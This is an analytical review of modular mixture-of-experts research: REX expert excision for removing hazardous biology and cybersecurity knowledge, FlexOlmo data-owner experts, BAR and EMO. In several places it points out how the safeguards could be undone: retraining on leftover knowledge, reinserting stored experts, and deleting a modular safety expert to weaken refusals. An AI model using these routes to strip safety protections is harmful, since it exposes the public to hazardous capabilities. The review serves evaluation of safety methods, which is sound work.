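Excision alone leaves biology scores of 63% to 70%. It removes about a third of the score above chance on Qwen3.5 and about a sixth on Gemma. Cleanup alone lowers the score much further in every setting. Most of the initial drop therefore comes from cleanup, which uses RMU, a method that later training easily reverses.

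Excision still seems to withstand fine-tuning better than RMU does. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the excised and cleaned models without putting the added experts back, the biology scores of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 rose to 63.0% and 64.6%, almost exactly their scores after excision alone (62.9% and 64.3%). Fine-tuning appears to have undone the cleanup but not the excision. In the other four settings, part of the cleanup survived as well.

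Putting the added experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and Jin and colleagues conclude from this that the knowledge is stored in those experts. But before the cleanup, the same experts made a difference of only 19 points (81.8% with them, 62.9% without). The gap may be larger after the cleanup because the cleanup disturbs hazardous tokens as they pass through the original experts of three early layers. If the added experts in those layers do most of the processing, the tokens avoid much of the disturbance, and later layers can use knowledge they already had. Putting back only the added experts of those three layers would test this. Until someone does, 19 points is a better estimate of what the added experts contribute.

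A control experiment showed that the choice of experts matters. On Intern-S2, after relocation but before cleanup, deleting eight random original experts per layer lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 78.9% on average over five trials, while deleting the eight added experts lowered it to 64.3%. The router also learned its task reasonably well, with the added experts' share of routing weight rising from 17–27% to 65–76% on biology text and from 15–22% to 35–47% on cybersecurity text. Separation was less complete on general text, where Intern-S2's added experts still received 20% of the weight in the biology setting, ten times the intended ceiling.

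It is less clear which parts of relocation are necessary. Jin and colleagues compared four variants on Intern-S2, using the biology score after excision but before cleanup. Gradient masking alone gave 68.4%. Adding only the block on general text gave 70.2%, adding only the routing losses gave 65.9%, and the full method gave 64.3%. These differences are small compared with the drop from 83.4%, and each variant was run only once. All four variants also began by copying experts and weakening the originals, so much of the drop may come from that step, which the comparison does not isolate.

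### The cost to ordinary ability

Jin and colleagues report in their abstract that excision changed Qwen3.5's MMLU score by less than 3 points. The score fell from 80.1% with the added experts to 77.2% without them. But the original model scored 82.4%, so the whole procedure lowered the score by 5.2 points. After fine-tuning, the model without the added experts scored 78.7%, 3.5 points below an original model with the same fine-tuning (82.2%). The RMU baseline lost no points on MMLU before fine-tuning.

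Much of the loss is in ordinary biology. On the ten MMLU biology and health subjects, Qwen3.5's score fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, and fine-tuning brought it back only to 72.8%. On all other subjects it fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. In the cybersecurity setting, the score on four computer-science subjects fell from 81.8% to 58.5%, but this hardly affected the overall result because these subjects make up 3% of the questions. Jin and colleagues interpret these drops as neighbouring knowledge being removed along with the target. The loss in biology matters to a medical student using the public model, and it shows that the added experts separate dangerous biology from the rest of biology only roughly.

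The REX paper also argues that the higher MMLU score of models with cleanup alone is a warning sign. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on the biology and health subjects with cleanup alone, compared with 68.2% with REX. A model that fails the WMDP questions but still does well on related ones may have learned only to fail that kind of question. This is plausible, and it fits how quickly such models recover. But it also means that REX may last partly because the model loses so much of its biology knowledge, in which case a finer separation would be less durable.

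The worst side effect was in mathematics, where Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 71.4% to 53.6% in the cybersecurity setting. About half of this loss came before the final excision, since the model with the added experts scored 63.1%. Fine-tuning raised the public model to 69.9%, compared with 72.2% for the fine-tuned original. Before fine-tuning, PDU, one of the unlearning baselines, did better than REX on both GSM8K (69.8%) and WMDP (25.1%). After fine-tuning, PDU's WMDP score was only 1.5 points higher than REX's. There was little reason to prefer the added experts for this model and subject.

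### Judging the model as delivered

Unlearning papers usually report a score taken straight after unlearning. Jin and colleagues think this is too early, because developers go on training a model before they release it, and the risk to the public depends on the hazardous knowledge left in the model at release. The timing changes the ranking of methods. On Gemma biology, gradient difference and RMU scored lower than REX right after unlearning (28.6% and 29.2% against 33.6%), but after fine-tuning they scored 77.4% and 60.8%, while REX scored 41.3%. REX had the lowest score of any usable method in all six settings.

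The principle is sound, but the experiments apply it unevenly. REX keeps the added experts in the model during fine-tuning and removes them just before delivery, whereas the nine baselines end with fine-tuning. A developer who can delay excision can also delay RMU and apply it to the finished instruction model, but nobody tested that. The scores for cleanup alone suggest that the comparison could be close. On Qwen3.5, RMU brought the original model's biology score down to 41.6%, and the delivered REX model scored 42.8%. On Intern-S2, the scores were 33.3% for RMU and 55.0% for REX. Unlearning at the end might damage what the model learned in fine-tuning, so these results don't show which method would do better.

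The baselines also were not designed for durability. Jin and colleagues describe several methods meant to make unlearning harder to reverse, such as TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, but did not include them in the comparison. Their claim that REX alone keeps the hazardous knowledge removed applies to the nine methods tested.

For open-weight models, measurement also needs to continue after delivery. Users who fine-tune the model do not have the added experts, so relearned knowledge cannot collect in those experts and be removed with them. In the experiment closest to this situation, the excised model was fine-tuned directly, and its biology score rose to between 56% and 65%. That is 16 points lower than with cleanup alone on all three models, a worthwhile advantage, but on Qwen3.5 only 40% of the original removal was left. The fine-tuning used instruction data without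 life-science material and was not an attempt to recover the removed knowledge.

The missing life-science material also makes it less clear why fine-tuning with the added experts works so well. If the data contained little biology, the router had little to divert. Jin and colleagues measured routing on the hazardous and general collections, but not on the instruction data. The complete model may instead already be able to answer biology questions through its added experts, so repairing the layers that the cleanup disturbed would help less during fine-tuning. The practical result for the developer is the same either way, but if the second explanation is right, there would be no protection once the experts are removed.

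### Deliberate retraining

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test whether fine-tuning the released model on hazardous text restores the hazardous knowledge. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot prevent such fine-tuning. The WMDP results are also limited to multiple-choice questions, with no adversarial prompts or tasks that require written answers.

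There is reason to expect such an attack to succeed with fairly little effort. After excision alone, the remaining parameters still score over 60% on biology, and ordinary fine-tuning recovers most of that performance. An attacker would therefore be building on leftover knowledge. A useful test would fine-tune the public model on increasing amounts of hazardous text and compare it with a model that had never seen such text, since the difference would show how much the leftover knowledge helps. University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* reports tests of another approach, in which models trained without harmful material resisted malicious updates.

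The stored experts are also a risk. They are a small part of the model, and anyone who obtained them could put them back into the public version without any training or hazardous text. The developer has to protect them as carefully as it would protect the full model.

### Use so far

The only known application of REX is by the same laboratory, in a 35-billion-parameter model built for safety research (*Safin-1.5*; Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026). They changed the method so that a single set of 16 added experts per layer covered both biology and cybersecurity. Removing that set removes the knowledge of both subjects, but a developer could no longer give a cybersecurity firm the cybersecurity knowledge without the biology.

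The results resemble those on Qwen3.5. The biology score fell from 82.6% to 36.2% after excision and cleanup, and the delivered model scored 40.8% after 250 million tokens of fine-tuning, so 90% of the removal survived. With cleanup alone, 3.4% of the removal survived. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the excised model directly, its score rose to 64.0%. They also gave the complete model safety training to resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers, then excised the experts again. The biology score was 43.7% and the cybersecurity score 33.2%, so the separation can survive more than one kind of later training. MMLU was 2 points lower than in the original after ordinary fine-tuning.

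This repetition is useful but not independent, because Cheng Jin is a lead author of both papers. It also does not include deliberate retraining. No other group appears to have replicated or criticised REX yet, and no publicly released model is known to use it. This may change, since the method is very new and the REX paper links to GitHub and Hugging Face, where researchers share code and models.

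Developers now have a reason to want something like REX. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of such technology. Such outside pressure could make developers accept a method whose main benefit is safety.

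Moonshot, however, used data filtering. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The reduction is modest, and nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Filtering also has to happen before or during training and, as Anthropic points out, produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. REX avoids both limits, which may appeal to a company that wants to sell the full version to approved customers.

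## FlexOlmo: experts assigned to separate datasets

REX has to gather knowledge that pretraining has already spread through a model. FlexOlmo, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in July 2025, avoids that problem by controlling which text each expert learns from. It keeps the layout of an MoE layer but assigns each expert to one data owner, such as a hospital or a government agency, who trains it without sharing the data. Deleting an expert then removes its owner's data from the model.

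### Earlier designs and what they trained jointly

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feed-forward layer of a transformer with eight experts, one for each of eight sources of text, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. During training, a document's source label determined which expert processed all its tokens, so there was no router to train. The researchers suggested that developers could later delete an expert to restrict access to unwanted text, such as hate speech.

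The separation was partial, because the experts shared attention layers that learned from all eight sources. Deleting the medical expert would not remove whatever the attention layers had learned from medical papers. DEMix's advantage over a dense model also shrank as the models grew. At 125 million parameters per processor, average perplexity was 17.8 with DEMix and 20.6 for a dense model. At 1.3 billion, the figures were 13.4 and 13.8, and a dense model that received the document's label as an extra token also reached 13.4.

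Branch-Train-Merge needs no joint training. Developers copy a common starting model, train each copy in full on one domain, and average the finished models' predictions or parameters. Averaging predictions keeps the models separate, so any of them is easy to leave out, but answering a question can require running several complete models. Branch-Train-MiX combines such models into a single MoE model. It uses their feed-forward layers as experts, averages their attention layers, and then trains the combined model on all the datasets together. The joint training gets the parts to work together, but it requires someone to hold all the data.

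### Training the experts apart

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, wanted a single MoE model without that joint step. Their procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary dense model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text, and give every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner turns the copy into a small MoE model with two experts per layer, both of which start as the public model's feed-forward network. One expert stays frozen, and so do the attention layers.
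3. The owner trains the other expert and its router row on 50 billion tokens of private data.
4. The owners hand over their experts and router rows but keep their data. The developer places all the experts beside the public one and stacks the rows into one router matrix.

Each owner trains an expert alongside the same frozen public expert and attention layers that the merged model uses, so experts from different owners remain compatible. In a test with four datasets, the merged model averaged 46.7 when owners trained their experts this way and 38.8 when they trained them without these shared frozen parts.

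An ordinary router learns all its rows together, by comparing experts on the same tokens. Here, each row has to come from one owner's data. Its starting value is

rᵢ = average of E(d) over a sample of 1,000 of the owner's documents

where E is an existing model that turns a document d into a vector, in this case of 4,096 numbers. Training then adjusts rᵢ while the public expert's row stays frozen. Random starting values worked less well, because the trained rows ended up very similar to one another and the router could not tell the experts apart.

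This leaves a problem. Each owner's row has competed only with the public row, never with another owner's. A mathematics row might learn to give a high score to anything that doesn't look like general web text, including computer code. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias bᵢ to each owner's expert, which then beats the public expert only if

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

Suppose the public expert scores 1.0 on a token of code and the mathematics expert scores 1.2. A bias of −0.5 lowers the mathematics expert's score to 0.7, so the public expert now scores higher. To outscore the public expert on mathematical text, the mathematics row has to score at least 0.5 higher than the public row before the bias is applied, which pushes it towards the features that distinguish mathematics from everything else. The bias raised the average in the four-dataset test from 45.8 to 46.7.

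### What the merged model can do

Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven datasets that stood in for private ones: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. The news and creative-writing sets were not actually private, because the researchers used a classifier to extract them from public web text. The merged model has 37 billion parameters but uses 20 billion for each token, because each layer runs four of its eight experts.

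The table gives some of the scores on the 31 tasks. The middle column is for the expert trained on the most relevant dataset, running without the other experts.

| Test | Public model | Relevant expert alone | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry writing | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
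| MMLU | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Average over all categories | 42.4 | – | 52.4 |

The merged model kept most of each specialist's ability, though it fell short of the specialists in poetry, mathematics and code. It also avoided their weaknesses, such as the code expert's low score of 29.5 on MMLU.

In their abstract, Shi and colleagues claim an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but the averages in their tables imply less. The average rises by 24%, from 42.4 to 52.4, and by 30% in the four-dataset test. About half of the 10-point rise comes from mathematics and code, which the public model could do almost none of. The claimed 10.1% advantage over earlier ways of merging models does match the tables, where the best earlier method, Branch-Train-Merge, averaged 47.6. Branch-Train-MiX did poorly in the smaller test, but Shi and colleagues allowed it only public text for its joint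 training step, which is not how its developers meant it to be used.

The FlexOlmo paper also compares FlexOlmo with a standard MoE model that could learn from all the datasets at once. This comparison used only four datasets and 24 tasks, with 100 questions per subtask. FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. The standard model averaged 46.3 with the same training compute, but it needed about twice as much compute per token and so saw only half the data. With all the data and double the compute, it reached 51.5, a score that isn't available to owners who refuse to pool their data. Keeping the datasets apart therefore doesn't seem to lower the score for a fixed amount of compute, but seems to lower it by about four points for a fixed amount of data.

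### Why deletion is exact for data

Write θ for everything that came from the public model: attention, the public expert and its router row. Owner i's expert and router row, φᵢ, result from training on that owner's dataset Dᵢ with θ held fixed, so

φᵢ = T(θ, Dᵢ)

where T is the training procedure. The full model consists of θ and φ₁ to φₙ. If the developer deletes φᵢ, everything that remains is a function of the public data and the other owners' data. Training on Dᵢ never changed any of it. The result is the same model, number for number, that the developer would have built if owner i had never taken part.

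REX and the methods for unlearning inside existing experts cannot offer this guarantee, because they start with attention layers and experts that have already learned from the unwanted text. Researchers can only test how much of that knowledge is left. FlexOlmo's guarantee follows from its training procedure and does not require a test.

The guarantee depends on skipping an optional step. To get the average of 52.4, Shi and colleagues trained a classifier on each private dataset to find similar public documents, then tuned all the router's rows together on those documents. Through the choice of documents, the private data influenced the rows that would remain after a deletion. That influence is probably slight, but the remaining model would not be exactly the one that would have existed without the owner. Skipping the tuning keeps the guarantee exact but lowers the average to 51.3. The model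 Ai2 released for download, described in its *Flex public 7B 1T*, omits the tuning. It has 33 billion parameters, since the educational-text expert is not public.

How well opting out works also depends on who runs the model. A hospital that withdraws its expert from a hosted service can be confident that the service no longer uses its data. If the expert was available for download, anyone who has a copy can keep using it.

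### Why this does not remove a capability

Removing a dataset removes an ability only if the model could not have learned it from other data. In the opt-out test, Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, and the model got worse at writing news while its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. But most of the ability did not depend on the news data. The public model, which never trained on the news set, scored 76.0 on news writing, and adding all seven experts raised this only to 80.7.

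The test is also a weak measure of what the model learned from the news data. The model continues an article from its first 32 tokens, and another language model grades the continuation for journalistic quality, coherence and clarity. These grades don't measure whether the model still knows facts that appeared only in the deleted articles.

Shi and colleagues report the opt-out result only for news, and the result would probably differ for mathematics. The public model scored 8.2 in mathematics, and none of the experts trained on other datasets exceeded 13.6 alone, so deleting the mathematics expert would probably remove most of the model's mathematical ability. Deleting an expert comes close to removing a capability when the expert's dataset is almost the only source of that capability, but nobody arranged the datasets to meet this condition.

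Hazardous knowledge is unlikely to be confined to one dataset. Facts about dangerous pathogens could occur in academic papers, educational text, Reddit discussions and the public web. A developer who wanted to remove them would first have to find that material in every dataset and move it all into one, which is the same sorting that data filtering requires. The experts can be only as good as the categories defined beforehand. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) gives this as the reason its later project, EMO, lets experts form their own specialities.

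If the sorting were thorough, the developer would keep a working expert for approved users, which filtering does not provide. The public version would also have no leftover hazardous knowledge for an attacker to build on, whereas REX's remaining parameters still scored over 60% on hazardous biology after excision alone. Shi and colleagues mention that researchers could similarly switch on an expert trained on toxic text to build toxicity classifiers, and leave it out of public products. They did not try this or test hazardous knowledge.

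There may be too little hazardous text to train an expert this way. Each FlexOlmo expert trained on 50 billion tokens, while relocation in REX used at most 273 million, including general text. A full-sized expert might have to train on a small hazardous collection hundreds of times, and it is unclear whether it would learn a usable skill or just memorise passages.

### Whether outsiders can recover the text

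An owner who withholds the data but publishes the expert could still leak some of the text, because language models memorise parts of their training data. To measure this, Shi and colleagues prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set. They sampled ten 256-token continuations per document and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. As a check, they ran the same test on a model trained 100 times on a small dataset and extracted 60% of the documents.

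In total, 0.7% of the mathematics documents could be extracted from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, compared with 0.1% from the public model, which was not trained on them, and 1.6% from a dense model that was. An attacker who downloads FlexOlmo can change the routing to rely more heavily on the mathematics expert, so the risk may be closer to 1.6%.

Shi and colleagues consider their result a likely upper limit because they believed mathematics was the smallest dataset, and its expert read it about three times. But their statistics list 20.3 billion tokens of mathematics and only 9.9 billion of Reddit. An expert would have to read the Reddit data about five times to reach 50 billion tokens, so leakage from the Reddit expert could be higher. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can affect the finished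 model. They did not measure how much this would reduce an expert's ability.

### The cost of few, large experts

FlexOlmo's experts are far larger, relative to the whole model, than those of an ordinary MoE model. Each has about 4.3 billion parameters, as many as all the feed-forward layers of the public model combined. Accuracy on MMLU rose as more experts ran per token, up to four. With four running, 54% of the model's parameters are active, compared with 3% to 10% in the production models described earlier.

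Shi and colleagues also tried the method on a stronger public model, adding only a mathematics expert and a code expert. The resulting model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for a dense model that started from the same checkpoint and received the same training compute. But it needed 2.5 times as much computation per token after training, so a company that answers millions of questions a day would keep paying for the extra computation.

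The load on FlexOlmo's experts is also hard to balance. A rule that spread tokens evenly over them would send mathematics to the news expert and defeat the purpose of the design. Each expert's workload therefore depends on what users ask for. If most users want code, the processors that hold the poetry expert do little, but the developer still has to pay for their memory.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their main aim is modularity rather than efficiency. FlexOlmo has the layout of an MoE model, and existing software can run it with little change. According to Hugging Face's *FlexOlmo*, the company added it to its widely used Transformers library in September 2025. But FlexOlmo lacks the efficiency gains that led developers to adopt the layout, so their use of MoE layers is little reason to expect them to adopt FlexOlmo. Its commercial appeal has to come from access to data that owners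 would otherwise withhold. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* names health care, government and finance as likely users and invites organisations with sensitive data to take part.

The main use of FlexOlmo outside Ai2 so far is by Danish Foundation Models, a project to build open Danish-language models, which took it as a starting point. Many of the institutions that would benefit, such as hospitals and public bodies, cannot share their data. The researchers found that full-sized experts would make the combined model too large for their partners' machines, so they developed a smaller version. Ai2 had no part in the work and did not fund it.

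Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, describe the smaller version. For each matrix in an expert, they store only an approximation of how it differs from the public expert's matrix W₀:

Wᵢ ≈ W₀ + BᵢAᵢ

Bᵢ has r columns and Aᵢ has r rows, so a small r leaves far fewer numbers to store. Each of the six available experts has its own r. The approximation reduced the model from 33.3 billion parameters to 10.8 billion, and with four active experts its average score rose from 45.5 to 47.2. Because each approximation depends only on the public expert and one owner's expert, deletion should remain exact.

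However, their tests left out the code, news and poetry tasks and the dedicated mathematics tests, which had accounted for much of the gain from FlexOlmo's experts. The best version cut the news expert to r = 1, less than a thousandth of its original size. That may have helped only because nothing in the evaluation required knowledge of the news. Their experiments also compressed Ai2's finished experts instead of training new ones on private data, so they did not test the case in which a hospital or public body contributes its own expert.

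### When the shared layers have to change

In FlexOlmo, data owners train their experts only to predict text. Before release, developers normally add post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to post-training with a method called BAR. The researchers started from a finished chat model with 7 billion parameters and trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

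Freezing the shared layers did not work for tool use or reinforcement learning. Calling software tools requires new special tokens, which the tool-use expert could not learn while the layers that read and write tokens were frozen. It scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no tool-use training. When those layers could change, it scored 46.4. In reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, the mathematics expert made no progress until the attention layers could change too. Morrison and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers can absorb new knowledge, but that changing behaviour also requires changing attention.

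BAR therefore unfreezes the shared parts in stages. They stay frozen while an expert trains on large amounts of domain text. The token layers become trainable during fine-tuning on example answers, and all the shared layers become trainable during reinforcement learning. Each expert then has its own altered copy of these layers, which BAR averages when it merges the experts. Finally, BAR trains a new router on a 5% sample of the fine-tuning data from every domain.

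The merged model averaged 49.1 over seven test categories. Repeating all the later training on all the data at once gave 50.5, and repeating only the post-training gave 47.8. Branch-Train-MiX averaged 46.7. Morrison and colleagues also replaced BAR's code expert with a better one, which raised the code score by 16.5 points and hardly affected most other scores. Like FlexOlmo, BAR takes a lot of compute to run. The average was 48.2 with four of the five experts active but only 36.8 with three.

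The averaging breaks the removal guarantee. If θ₀ stands for the original shared layers and θᵢ for the copy trained with expert i, the merged model's shared layers are

θ₀ + ¼ Σ (θᵢ − θ₀), with i running over the four domains.

Deleting the mathematics expert leaves behind a quarter of the change that mathematics training made to the shared layers, as well as a router that learned from mathematical examples. These traces might be harmless, but someone would have to measure them, as with unlearning. The table shows which data trained each part of the five designs.

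| Design | Experts | Attention and other shared layers | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix | Own domain | All domains | None trained |
| Branch-Train-Merge | Own domain (complete models) | None shared after the starting model | None trained |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Own domain, then all | Average of separate copies, then all domains | All domains |
| FlexOlmo, without router tuning | Own dataset | Public data only | Each row on its own dataset |
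| BAR | Own domain plus general examples | Average of separate copies | Sample of all domains |

A developer who kept every expert's copy of the shared layers could probably restore the guarantee by averaging the copies again without the unwanted one and retraining the router without that domain's examples. This would reproduce the model they would have built without the data, and it would take fairly little compute because the router is small. People who have only the merged model could not do this. Morrison and colleagues tested adding and upgrading experts but do not describe a procedure for removing them.

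BAR supports the strong form of the erosion argument, although the pressure came from capability, not cost. The frozen layers that gave FlexOlmo its guarantee became an obstacle when developers wanted to teach new behaviour. BAR aimed to update parts of a model cheaply, which did not require exact removal.

BAR gives another example of an ability that comes from more than one dataset. The original model scored 11.8 on code. A model with only the mathematics expert scored 22.1, although the specialised part of its training contained mathematics and no code. The general examples mixed into its fine-tuning may account for some of the gain. Deleting a code expert would not remove this gain.

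Making safety behaviour modular can make it easy to remove. With the other three experts but no safety expert, the model scored 74.9 on tests that mainly measure whether it refuses harmful requests. Adding the safety expert raised the score to 94.0. If a developer released such a model with open weights, any user could delete that expert and remove much of the gain without any training.

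## EMO: training experts to form usable groups

Wang and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Ai2, released EMO in May 2026. In FlexOlmo, people decide in advance which dataset each expert learns from, whereas EMO's experts form groups by subject during training, without anyone labelling the text. Someone who needs only one subject can load only the relevant group. EMO has the same architecture as an ordinary MoE model and differs mainly in the rule that limits which experts a token may use during pretraining.

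### An earlier attempt without labels

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had a similar aim. They divided both the feed-forward and the attention layers into modules and replaced the usual balancing loss with

L = −H(m) + average of H(m | x)

H(m) is the entropy of module use over a whole batch, and H(m | x) is the entropy of the router's probabilities for a single token x. Minimising L spreads the batch over all the modules while concentrating the router's probabilities for each token on a few of them.

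This loss does not affect which tokens end up together. Suppose a layer has two modules and the router sends half the tokens to each with complete certainty. H(m) is then ln 2 and the second term is zero, so L is −0.69, its lowest possible value. L is the same whether the modules divide the tokens into medicine and law or into nouns and verbs. If they divide them into nouns and verbs, a user who wants only medicine still needs both modules.

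ModuleFormer therefore forms its task-specific groups after pretraining. The developer fine-tunes the model on one task with an extra loss that minimises H(m), which concentrates the work in fewer modules. The developer then deletes the modules that the task rarely uses. Shen and colleagues report that this pruning does not reduce performance on the task. But each new task needs its own fine-tuning, whereas the groups in EMO already exist when pretraining ends.

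### Document pools

Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so Wang and colleagues use the boundaries between documents as a substitute for subject labels. For each document, an MoE layer does the following during training:

1. It calculates the router's probabilities for every token and averages them over the document's T tokens: p̄ᵢ = (1/T) Σ pᵢ(x_t), with t running over the tokens.
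2. It takes the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
3. It selects each token's k experts from that pool only.

For example, take a layer with four experts that runs one per token, a pool size of two, and a document of three tokens.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| virus | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
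| replicates | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. An ordinary router would send "The" to expert 4, which might handle grammatical articles in every kind of text. EMO sends it to expert 2, the better of the two in the pool, so expert 2 learns to process them in medical writing. Over many documents, each pool has to learn everything its subject requires, including grammar, which is why it can later work without the other experts.

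The pool size d controls how strict the rule is. Wang and colleagues first tried a fixed size of 32 in a layer of 128 experts. The model scored 36.6% on MMLU when they kept 32 experts but only 33.6% with all 128, because it had never learned to use more than 32 on one document. When they instead drew d at random between 8 and 128 during training, the scores rose from 29.6% to 33.7% with 8 experts, from 36.6% to 37.0% with 32, and from 33.6% to 38.1% with all 128.

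Pools also require global load balancing. If a document's tokens use 16 of 128 experts evenly, the balancing loss for that document alone is about 128 × 16 × (1/16 × 1/16) = 8, compared with 1 if they used all 128 evenly. Local balancing would therefore push the tokens out of their pool. In practice, training was unstable with local balancing and steady with global balancing.

### The full model

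EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active. Each layer has 128 experts and runs 8 per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final stage. For comparison, they trained an ordinary MoE model with the same architecture on the same data. This model is a fair baseline because it outperformed OLMoE, which was trained on five times as much text.

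Wang and colleagues say that EMO matches the ordinary model when all its experts are available. It does on MMLU, where it scored 42.8% and the ordinary model 42.4%. On tasks that require written answers, EMO did slightly worse, scoring 12.0% against 13.9% on GSM8K and averaging 57.9 against 59.7 on five question-answering tests. The GSM8K gap could be chance, because the test has only about 1,300 questions. The other five tests have almost 40,000 questions in total, so chance in the questions is unlikely to explain the gap on those. But each model was trained only once, and two runs of the same recipe can differ. EMO may slightly reduce quality, and a developer would want to measure the effect at a larger scale.

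### Keeping only one group

To choose a group for a subject, Wang and colleagues run a few examples through the model, rank the experts in each layer by how much the router uses them, and keep the top ones. For MMLU, they sorted the 57 subjects into 17 categories and chose a separate group for each category. They used 40% of the questions to select experts and the other 60% to test them. One example was enough to find a good group if it came with several worked questions and answers.

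EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average when reduced to 32 of its 128 experts, and about 3 points when reduced to 16. The ordinary model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. A 15-point loss on MMLU would leave it barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With 8 experts, the ordinary model's answers to GSM8K problems broke down into repeated numbers, while EMO still wrote coherent sentences, although its answers were often wrong.

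These small models have low scores, so losing a few points takes away a larger share of their ability than it would in a production model. EMO's MMLU score fell from 42.8% to 39.9% with 16 experts, a loss of 16% of its score above chance. The averages also leave out MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category, because no single group should suit it. On those questions, EMO's groups did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the groups are specialised.

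In the remaining categories, the groups did at least as well as models trained from scratch to fit the same memory. These comparisons used versions trained on 130 billion tokens. A 32-expert group from EMO matched or beat an ordinary MoE model with 32 experts, and an 8-expert group scored nearly twice as high on GSM8K as a dense model of similar size. A user with limited memory would therefore lose no performance by using a group from the large model instead of a small model, at least for a subject that has a clear group.

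Developers who already have an ordinary model may not need to train a new one from scratch. Wang and colleagues trained the ordinary model on one trillion tokens, then introduced document pools for the final 50 billion, about 5% of the training. The table compares the resulting model with EMO.

| Experts kept | MMLU, EMO | MMLU, late pools | GSM8K, EMO | GSM8K, late pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
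| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 | 12.0 | 13.0 |

With 16 experts, the late version lost 6.9 points on MMLU, compared with 2.9 for EMO, but it still did much better than an ordinary model usually does. This matters for the retrofit strategy because a developer could try the rule on a finished model for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. But a late change brings only part of the benefit, as with Qiu and colleagues' balancing rule.

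### What the groups contain

Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents, sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by the router's probabilities, and had a language model describe each cluster. In the ordinary model, the clusters corresponded to classes of words such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In EMO, they corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics, and film and music. Most tokens of an EMO document fell into one cluster. A separate cluster held the first token of every document, for which the router has no earlier context. From the second token on, the routing usually followed the same pattern for the rest of the document.

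EMO's training rule forces tokens from one document to share experts, but separate documents on the same subject also share experts, which the rule does not require. Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing average expert use across 24 types of web page. On a scale where 1 means identical use, most pairs of page types scored above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO's later layers. The early layers of both models showed little division by subject.

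The difference between EMO and ordinary models is one of degree. *ELDR* (2026), a study of efficient MoE serving, found that code, mathematics, medical and legal requests each disproportionately use a different set of experts in three existing models. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) introduces a way to find domain-specialised experts in models that handle images and text, using only the router's weights. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) found that five examples were enough to identify over 90% of the experts that matter most for a subject in DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained without document pools.

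EASY-EP, the method from that study, also considers how much each expert changes the layer's output. When Wang and colleagues applied it to their ordinary model, it chose better large groups than ranking experts by use did, but performance still fell sharply as the groups got smaller. Both methods worked well on EMO. The ordinary model's experts seem to depend too much on one another for a better selection method to solve the problem.

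### Keeping a group and deleting it

These experiments show that a model can handle a subject using only that subject's group of experts. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge needs the opposite test, which deletes the group and checks whether the rest of the model can still handle the subject. Wang and colleagues ran only the first kind of test, and their released evaluation code supports only that kind.

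A model can pass the first test and fail the second. If two separate groups of 16 experts had both learned biology, either would do well alone, and deleting one would leave the other still able to do biology. Similar overlap is likely in EMO because its pool sizes are random. They are drawn evenly between 8 and 128 and average 68, so a typical biology document could use more than half of the experts in a layer. Many experts outside the 16 most used for biology will have learned from such documents, and the attention layers learned from every document.

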